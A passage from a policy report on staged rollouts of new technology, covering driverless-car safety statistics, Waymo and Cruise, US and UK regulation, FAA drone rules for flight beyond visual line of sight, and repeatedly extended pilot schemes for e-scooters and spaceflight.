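A limit on a technology, like a speed limit, needs an agreed unit of measurement. Koh and Sanguanmoo's models represent the level of a technology as a single number, which they suggest could stand for things such as the computation used to train an AI model, the state of the research frontier, or how widely people use a product. These can change separately. For example, a company might keep its number of users constant while replacing its model with a much more capable one.

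If a regulator caps only one of these numbers, companies have a reason to expand the others, and the guarantee in the theorems no longer applies. If it caps all of them, it has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. It also has to choose between a limit for each company and one for the whole industry, since ten companies with 10,000 users each can reach 100,000 people with similar models and similar faults. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems involve a single company, and they don't establish where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

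## What have driverless-car pilots shown, and what rules followed?

Driverless cars are a good test of how staged rollouts work in practice, because officials can withdraw the cars and count their crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began carrying the public without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded city by city.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

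If the cars kill people at a rate of F per mile, their chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing when cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole test fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

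That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and one with two deaths about 578 million. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Police reports recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers on that measure.

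Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that regulators would need rules designed to change with the technology. Their calculations also treat the car as unchanging, although companies keep replacing its software.

### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after the decision to allow the cars on the road.

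The record still does not show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The 275-million-mile figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including some they did not cause. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time, so a low count proves little. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

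Less severe crashes are frequent enough to compare. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
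| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo's researchers calculated crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because police never hear about roughly a third of them. Waymo's count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

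Chance can't explain a gap this large, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If Waymo's true rate would normally produce nine such crashes, that would still be about 85 per cent fewer than human drivers would have. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end collisions, which account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

Waymo chose the method and published the result, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22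 per cent that they judged a person would probably have reported to the police.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The city figures depend heavily on method, so the overall injury figure deserves more trust.

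IIHS could do this only for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it. The same records contain 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, then a rival controlled by General Motors, and 10 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns. Without the mileage, outsiders can't tell whether those are good or bad records.

Both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so part of its advantage could come from having new vehicles. But Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers of vehicles built from 2018 to 2021. Waymo's comparison also covers only cities without appreciable snowfall, excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and combines results from many versions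 of its software.

### Failures that crash counts missed

A driverless car can break the law or block an ambulance without hitting anyone. Regulators acted on several problems of this kind in 2025 and 2026, and these hardly show in the crash figures.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its lights flashing. Waymo's cars in Austin illegally passed such buses at least 19 times in the first months of the 2025 school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo updated the software on 3,067 vehicles in November and formally recalled them in December. Such a recall is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. School officials reported at least three more incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025).

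Another followed on 12 January 2026. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that a remote worker in Michigan had wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Austin's school district recorded thousands of such violations that year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. Nobody has published how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus, so Waymo may be better or worse than human drivers at this. The failure was still serious, because Waymo had thought the problem was fixed.

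A similar thing happened with floods. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and issued an interim update to keep them off roads where the National Weather Service had warned of flooding. AutoConnectedCar (2026) reports that cars in Georgia then met floodwater that had risen before the warnings came.

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists one incident in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the company restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update began 66 days after the first incident. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so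 a crash in one of these zones would not have counted in it.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire crews, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to present solutions by the end of the month and wrote that such scenes are "not rare or extreme", as The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported. Zoox also recalled its software after a car drove into heavy smoke at a fire.

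Even with these failures, a city with Waymo's record on injuries and school buses would probably have safer streets overall. But the failures show that a regulator needs a second kind of evidence, which takes far less driving to collect. A company can stage a stopped school bus or a coned-off lane on a test track and repeat the test after every software update. Such tests can't measure overall safety, but they could have exposed some of these faults before the public encountered them.

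### The cost of waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examined the opposite mistake, waiting too long, by comparing futures in which driverless cars went on sale at different times. Nidhi Kalra, who had worked on the mileage calculation, wrote it with David Groves.

In one scenario, consumers could buy driverless cars in 2020 that were 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars became about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and accounted for 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators held the cars back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect. People then adopted them faster, and they reached the same share in 30 years. By 2070, early introduction had saved about 1.1 million lives and late introduction 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them.

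Much of the benefit comes from putting the cars on sale 20 years sooner, which gives them 20 more years to prevent deaths. The rest comes from the model's assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra warned that one bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the best date was probably between the two dates. RAND also disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

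The harder problem is that nobody could have confirmed the starting condition. By the 2016 report's method, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is 10 per cent below the human rate would take about 22 billion miles, about 80 times the distance Waymo has driven. A regulator would have to either wait for this proof, which would mean waiting for something close to the second future, or trust other evidence, such as injuries, simulations and track tests.

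In 2017, there was no accepted test of a driverless car's safety and no agreement on how safe one should be. Federal law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that did not meet the normal safety standards, if it could show that they were as safe as ones that did. Companies wanted the limit raised to as many as 100,000. In testimony to Congress titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) suggested a staged rollout, allowing a small number first and raising the limit once the cars had shown their safety in use. Someone would still have had to decide how safe the cars must be before the limit could rise.

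### California's permits

California built a staged permit system with no pass mark. A 2012 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for driverless cars, long before anyone had a useful safety record. Rules for testing with a trained driver took effect in September 2014, and rules for testing without a driver and for public use followed in April 2018. Companies need a separate permit for each of these three stages, and those that want to carry passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

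Companies had to report crashes, submit test records, and certify that their cars met the state's requirements. No rule set how many miles or how few crashes a company needed for the next permit. Waymo received the first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018, and Waymo and Cruise received permits for public use in September 2021.

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let both companies charge fares at any hour across San Francisco. The city's fire department had already logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. The federal warning about the same problem came almost three years later. Eight days after the vote, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision between one of its cars and a fire engine.

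On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

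The suspension took 22 days to impose, far less time than any of the rules. It also affected only one company, so Waymo kept operating and building the record described above. But the department depended on Cruise for the crucial evidence, so a crash threshold would not have helped if the company could leave out the worst part of a crash.

California has since moved towards more specific conditions. A law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to send the company a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In April 2025 the department proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries.

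A minimum mileage guarantees some experience, but 50,000 miles is a weak test of safety. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. Showing that a car has no more injury crashes than human drivers would take about 800,000 miles without one, or more if any occurred. Requiring that much before a car may drive without a supervisor would favour large companies, so a state could reasonably ask for it at a later stage.

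### The federal path

The federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while states control licensing, registration and traffic law. Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors, and were mostly written for vehicles with human drivers. No federal standard specifies how well a computer must drive.

The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, began with policy statements in 2016 and voluntary guidance in 2017. NHTSA then asked for comment on standards that get in the way of vehicles without manual controls, in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), and on how it could define and assess safe automated driving, in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme to evaluate vehicles with automated driving systems.

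The first binding rule specific to automated driving was a duty to report crashes, which NHTSA imposed in 2021. Before that, the agency learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them. NHTSA issued the rule because it lacked evidence, and its existing powers let it do so by order. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

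NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting requirement in June 2025. The agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that some kinds of crash had seldom led to any follow-up, and that several companies had often reported the same crash. From June to December 2025, the agency received 517 reports involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its contact with companies about reported crashes had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

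Four years of reports gave the change a reasonable basis, and IIHS thinks the new damage threshold is closer to the level of damage that people report to the police. The change still did not require companies to report mileage, which researchers need most. The form also left out the postcode of each crash for a few months, until NHTSA put it back in September 2025.

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it would start writing performance requirements for automated driving, more than five years after it first asked the public how to do it. During the same months it moved faster on removing requirements. It proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and in June it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

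These changes are less drastic than they may sound. Despite its headline, Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal, which would keep stopping distances the same. A wiper doesn't help a computer that relies on roof-mounted sensors. The difficulty is that the proposal comes before any standard for the software's competence. A pedal gives a person in the car some chance of stopping it if the software fails, so removing it makes that competence matter more.

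The agency then allowed such vehicles into commercial service before the standard was ready. On 30 July 2026 it let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals each year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Kalra had recommended this small first phase, with the same limit, nine years earlier.

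NHTSA can now loosen or tighten an exemption's operating conditions in response to evidence as a company's technology develops, without rewriting the exemption. But the agency's explanation of the system gives no mileage or crash rate that would justify wider use or lead to tighter conditions. Zoox did not publish its mileage in the years IIHS studied. Unless it starts doing so, the public will not be able to compare its crash rate with Waymo's when the two years end.

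*The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) summarises the national strategy that the department published on 3 September 2026. The strategy covers the years to 2030, replaces the earlier policy statements and imposes no binding duties. It promises to update old standards and speed up exemptions, and confirms that NHTSA is preparing the first formal notice on minimum competence for automated driving. That notice will only ask for comment. NHTSA must then publish a proposal, consider more comments and issue a final rule, and companies will probably get time to comply.

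Morrison wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That is possible, but federal vehicle rules are often delayed, as the automatic emergency braking mandate has been. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards. If the consortium runs for three years from its announcement, it will finish in mid-2029, so the agency would have to write the standard from interim results or miss Morrison's target.

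There is a target date, but the content is still undecided. Morrison describes tests of "behavioral competencies", objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether its car passes. US law requires that objectivity because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it makes the tests slow to write. Measuring stopping distance is simple, but a test for emergency scenes must specify the positions of the vehicles, lights, smoke and people, and a company might train its car for exactly that layout.

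Other countries have taken a different approach. In June 2026 a United Nations body adopted global rules for automated driving, with American support. The draft required companies to have a system for managing safety, present a documented argument that the car is safe, and monitor it after release. Assessors can apply these requirements to any design, but doing so takes more judgement than a pass-or-fail test.

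The incidents of 2025 and 2026 helped prompt the American effort, but the agency had identified the gap by 2020. It had not said in advance how many recalls or crashes would make it act. In the meantime, recalls fixed faults, often within weeks, but only after the cars had made the mistakes in public.

### Britain's law before the pilots

Britain passed its law before driverless cars were in wide use. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, to review the law on automated vehicles. They reported in January 2022, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government expects to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, about nine years after the review began.

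The commissions were trying to settle questions that more driving would not have answered, such as who is responsible when nobody is driving. No British crash record prompted the Act. The Act makes a company responsible for how its authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving errors. Withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information can be a crime, which addresses the problem California had with Cruise.

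Britain's earlier passenger trials kept staff on board. From 2023 to early 2025, for example, automated buses carried passengers across the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland with a safety driver at the wheel, until the operator ended the service because too few people used it. Such a trial mostly tests the machine and the human together. The same is true of Utah's prescriptions when a doctor approves each one.

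In June 2025 the British government moved the planned start of small commercial pilots without a safety driver from 2027 to spring 2026. It expected taxi-like and bus-like services, which need local consent as well as a national permit. Ministers justified the earlier date mainly by economic growth, citing estimates of 38,000 jobs and £42 billion by 2035. Britain therefore also planned to let some cars run before its full safety system was in place, although it had already settled the legal framework.

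Unlike the American authorities, Parliament chose a safety level in advance. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, whose record includes crashes caused by drink and exhaustion.

The standard is also harder to check. Waymo's researchers would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. American figures give a rough idea of the difference. In her 2017 testimony, Kalra reported 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, with drink, distraction or tiredness present in up to 41.5 per cent of fatal crashes. Leaving out all those crashes would lower the rate to about 0.65 and raise the distance a fleet must drive without a death from about 270 million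 miles to 460 million. British roads have a lower death rate, so the distance there would be longer still. Officials will have to judge the first cars mainly by other means, such as scenario tests and the company's documented safety case.

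## Why has the United States taken so long to write a general rule for long-range drone flights?

In the United States, a drone operator normally has to keep the aircraft in sight. Flying it farther, or "beyond visual line of sight," requires special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2012, Congress told the FAA to speed up the integration of drones into American airspace. As of 3 December 2026, the agency still had no general rule for long-range flights, although the White House was reviewing a final text.

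Long-range drones can't fly until the FAA approves the operator, whereas driverless cars could carry passengers on American roads before any federal standard for their software existed. Waiting to write a general drone rule therefore protects other aircraft, and the people who lose out are mainly those who would have used the drones. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics as the main uses.

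### What a rule has to settle

An operator who can see a drone can also see a helicopter approaching and move the drone out of its way. Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), relies on this. It requires the drone to give way to all other aircraft and the operator to watch the sky around it. Once the drone is out of sight, the operator needs another way to detect nearby aircraft.

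Many aircraft carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Drone operators can pick up the signal from a few miles away, and most of the FAA's permissions for long-range flight rely on it. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to carry the transmitter, and they often fly as low as drones. Some police and military aircraft may switch theirs off.

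The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the alternatives in *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Extra sensors also make a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something.

A rule also has to settle who is responsible when software flies the drone. Part 107 holds one person responsible for watching one drone, which makes little sense if a delivery company has a few staff supervising a fleet that steers itself.

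### Waivers and pilots

Since 2016, operators have been able to ask the FAA to waive parts of Part 107. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, the agency received 17,098 requests for waivers of all kinds, according to GAO's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023). The FAA approved about 20 per cent and denied about 63 per cent. FAA officials said most of the rejected applicants had left out information. Applicants complained that they could not tell what the agency wanted, and GAO found that the FAA's guidance told them to explain how they would avoid collisions but gave no example of a method the agency would accept.

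The FAA and its partners also ran several programmes to gather evidence.

| Programme | Purpose | What it produced | What rule writers did with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test sites, under the 2012 law | Test complex flights and new equipment | Flight data, eventually from seven sites | The FAA had no plan for analysing the data until GAO asked for one in 2020 |
| Traffic management pilot, 2017–2020 | Try out a system for keeping drones apart at low altitude | Demonstrations and a report in 2021 | The FAA could not give GAO an example of a lesson used in a finished rule |
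| Integration Pilot Program, 2017–2020 | Solve technical and legal problems with state, local and tribal governments | More than 21,000 flights | The committee advising on the long-range rule never received the final report |
| BEYOND, first phase, 2020–2024 | Make long-range flight routine, and study its benefits and public concerns | 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond visual line of sight | Auditors found little use; the government says the data informed the coming rule |
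| North Texas evaluation, flights from 2024 | See whether several companies can share the same airspace | Data from commercial flights, including deliveries | The FAA cited it in its 2025 proposal |

The Integration Pilot Program ended in October 2020, and the FAA took 14 months to publish the results. It blamed the delay on a review involving outside organisations. By then, it had appointed a committee of industry, government and academic members to recommend a rule for long-range flights. The committee wrote in March 2022 that it had not received the report and so could not consider the pilot's lessons.

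### What BEYOND measured

BEYOND was the largest of these pilots and the most relevant to long-range flight. In June 2025, the Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, published a review of the programme. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that operators had flown fewer than 763 of more than 44,000 long-range flights, about 2 per cent, without a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft. Companies need to fly without observers to make long-range flights profitable, and regulators writing a rule have to decide whether they can do so safely. Like Britain's bus trials with safety drivers, BEYOND provided little evidence about whether they can.

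Even if none of those 763 flights ended in a collision, the arithmetic used for driverless cars would show only that collisions happen on fewer than about one flight in 250. At that rate, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day could have four collisions daily. Collisions are far too rare for a pilot programme of this size to measure how often they happen. Staged encounters would be more useful, because they could measure how often a detection system notices an approaching aeroplane early enough for the drone to avoid it.

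The FAA set six performance targets for BEYOND, and participants as a group met only one. Another target was for each participant to complete eight long-range flights in a month without an observer and then increase the number. Three of the eight participants partly met it. The target measured only the number of flights, so even fully meeting it would not have shown whether the flights were safe enough.

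The records also had errors. The FAA recorded one operator's flights as having observers, but the operator told the auditors they had none, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Two participants accounted for 95 per cent of long-range flights, so misclassifying one busy operator's flights could make the 2 per cent figure much too low.

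The auditors found that the FAA did not combine its drone data across offices and was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. The team writing the rule had decided that it no longer needed data on social and economic benefits, although collecting it was one of BEYOND's purposes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion* (August 2026) credited BEYOND with "critical real-world operational and safety data" that informed the coming rule. Both accounts could be true, since staff can learn from a pilot program without analysing its data systematically, but the department did not identify any provision that the data had changed.

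The North Texas evaluation had a clearer effect. In July 2024, the FAA allowed several companies to fly beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace around Dallas, using a shared system to coordinate their routes. In its proposed rule, the FAA concluded from this that companies could run many parts of such a system themselves if they followed a common technical standard. The evaluation was useful because it tested an arrangement that the rule might adopt.

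The FAA may also have learned from waivers. Officials told GAO that lessons from earlier waivers shaped the 2021 rule that let many operators fly over people or at night without one, but they could not document which lessons they had used. The waiver database also had no searchable field for identifying the riskier flights, which would have been the most useful to study.

### The 2025 proposal

In 2023, the FAA expected to propose a rule for long-range flights early the following year. It did not, and in May 2024 Congress gave it four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to finish the rule. The FAA published the proposal, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months after the first deadline and two months after President Trump ordered the agency to issue it within 30 days.

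The proposed rule would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their loads fly up to 400 feet above the ground, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Its weight limit is 24 times the one in Part 107, so most of the evidence from Part 107 waivers concerns much smaller aircraft. The proposal would also move responsibility for safety away from individuals, according to AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* Operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems from hackers, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that some employees would need government security checks.

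The most disputed part of the proposed rule would reverse a basic rule of the air by often requiring crewed aircraft to give way to drones if they don't broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that do broadcast would keep priority. There are exceptions around airports and heliports, in some busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A glider pilot generally can't see a small drone well enough to avoid it, so in practice the pilot would need to carry a transmitter. According to AirData, a drone software company, more than half of the nearly 3,100 public comments concerned these right-of-way provisions. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about them again.

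The president's order also set a 240-day deadline for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) dates this deadline to 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper to 2 April, apparently because they counted from different starting points. The FAA missed both dates. It sent the final rule to the White House on 10 July, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that its contents were not public. The review was still going on as of 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Congress's deadline is 7 December.

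The department announced BEYOND's second phase in August, before the rule was final, and plans to add up to eight participants. Congress, not the FAA, authorised this phase in 2024 and extended the programme to 2029. The new phase includes flights at airports and across borders, and *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it has different performance measures. In the announcement, the department did not name any result that would lead the FAA to change the rule.

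### Why it took so long

DroneXL attributes the missed 2026 deadline to the conflict with crewed aviation, not to bureaucratic drift. This convincingly explains the delay since August 2025, but the conflict was not new. The advisory committee had recommended in March 2022 that aircraft without transmitters give way to drones, and the FAA then took 41 months to publish a similar proposal with exceptions.

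Evidence that a cheap portable transmitter worked in any aircraft could have reduced the conflict, because the rule would then be much easier for pilots to comply with. The FAA tested prototypes in May and June 2024, more than two years after the committee's report, and found that the signal weakened depending on the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it faced and the aircraft's structure. Another 40,000 drone flights with observers would not have shown this. The rest of the dispute is about who should bear the burden. General aviation groups want every drone to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, while drone companies object to the weight of the equipment.

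The technical problem of detecting and avoiding other aircraft is real, but it explains less of the delay than the FAA suggested. In 2023, officials told GAO that a rule would not be feasible until industry had developed a standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. They also said they could not give applicants detailed guidance because they were still defining their own requirements, so companies had to design equipment without knowing what the FAA would require. The agency proposed the rule in 2025, although its own roadmap shows work on detection continuing until 2030. It could do so because the proposal describes what a drone system must achieve and leaves much of the method to later standards.

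The lack of a safety target probably caused more of the delay. The 2022 committee asked the FAA to set an acceptable level of risk for every kind of drone operation. Until the agency chose one, no number of flights could show that long-range drones were safe enough. Ten years after Congress's first instruction, FAA officials could truthfully tell GAO that they were "still in the data collection phase", because nobody had defined when that phase would end.

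Limited capacity at the FAA also contributed to the delay. Several FAA offices reviewed each unusual request, and ten of the 15 companies and industry groups GAO interviewed had received conflicting advice from them. The agency repeatedly postponed an overall drone strategy, and GAO still listed its request for a complete one as unfulfilled in March 2026. Handling roughly 5,700 waiver requests a year took up staff time that a general rule would have saved. The FAA has since become faster at handling waivers. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists a waiver process improved with AI, and the agency had approved more than 1,000 long-range waivers by December 2025, compared with 190 by October 2024. Faster waivers help operators but also make the lack of a rule easier to tolerate.

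Security is a weaker explanation for the delay. The FAA published the proposal jointly with the Transportation Security Administration, so a second agency had to agree to the text, but most public comments were about right of way. Political priority seems to have mattered more. FAA staff had started drafting by January 2023, but the proposal appeared only after the president's order. The last part of the delay therefore probably came from getting an existing draft approved and had little to do with evidence.

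### Europe's categories

The European Union's general drone rules took effect in December 2020, two months after BEYOND began. According to GAO, they divide flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no authorisation but must stay within set limits. Flights in the "specific" category need approval from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The riskiest flights, in the "certified" category, require certification and licensing, as in conventional aviation.

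Europe did not have to solve the detection problem before writing its rules, because long-range flights can get approval in the specific category. European regulators still decide many cases individually, as the FAA does with waivers, but their risk assessment is the normal legal route to approval, whereas a waiver is an exception to a ban. FAA officials told GAO that having to work through exceptions limits how far they can standardise waivers.

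Nine of GAO's 15 interviewees thought other countries were further ahead on drone regulation, but FAA officials disagreed. GAO compared the rules but not accidents or numbers of flights, so we can't tell from this which system has worked better. Europe has shown that a regulator can set out the categories and the route to approval early, then add the technical standards as evidence arrives. The FAA could have done much the same after the committee reported in 2022, using the waivers it had already granted as the first examples of acceptable flights.

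## Why do pilots and learning periods keep being extended?

The FAA's drone pilot programs kept collecting data for years because nobody had decided what would end them. Something similar has happened with electric scooters in England. In July 2020 the government let companies rent them out in 32 areas, in trials due to end in November 2021. Ministers have extended the trials five times, and they are still running. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) gives a reason for each extension.

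| New end date | Stated reason |
| --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Covid-19 had slowed the start of the trials |
| November 2022 | The department had issued new safety guidance |
| May 2024 | Time to reflect on what further evidence might be needed |
| May 2026 | To learn more about use, safety, the environment and travel habits since the pandemic |
| May 2028 | To fill gaps on safety and local conditions, and study how scooters serve the new government's "missions" |

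The Covid extension is easy to defend, because travel during a pandemic is a poor guide to ordinary travel. The extension to May 2024 is much harder to defend, since its purpose was to work out what else to study. None of the five reasons includes a casualty rate, or any other result, that would lead ministers to legalise scooters or ban them. Without one, ministers can always extend the trials to learn more. The latest extension added questions about the goals of a government that took office four years after the trials began.

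More rentals also can't settle the hardest question, what to do about privately owned scooters, which remain illegal on public roads. Trial riders need a driving licence, and their scooters are insured and limited to 15.5 miles an hour. The safety body PACTS said rental schemes had casualty levels similar to cycling but warned that scooter accidents are widely under-reported, the Guardian reported in 2025. That is fairly good news about rentals, but it does not show how safely people would ride their own scooters.

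### Extending is cheap

Officials who end a pilot have to defend a permanent rule or a ban, either of which will draw objections, while those who extend it only have to defend a new date. Clyde & Co's *Electric scooters when might the government legislate* points out that the British approach to e-scooters gives ministers a lot of flexibility but investors and pedestrians no certainty.

The US Congress has done much the same with spacecraft, through what it calls a learning period. This is a period when regulators may not make rules, or choose not to, so that experience can build up. In 2004, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from writing general safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft, to give a new industry room to develop. Congress has renewed the ban several times, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human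 Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), by which time it will have lasted 23 years.

Renewing the learning period for commercial human spaceflight has needed little debate. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* reports that a 2023 renewal was part of a stopgap law that kept the federal government open. Members of Congress could not vote against the renewal without also voting against funding the government. In 2024, Congress moved the expiry date from March to May, then to the following January, and then to 2028.

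Congress extended the learning period even though RAND had concluded in 2023, in an independent assessment that Congress required, that it should expire. The FAA told Congress the same year that both it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. But the FAA also admitted that its indicators of readiness had no "specific and measurable metrics", so supporters of another renewal could always say that the industry was not ready.

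The bar also delays the start of rule-making. In 2023, the FAA expected to need about five years to publish a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). If that estimate still holds and Congress lets the bar lapse in 2028, the FAA will publish the rule around 2033.

### An early trigger

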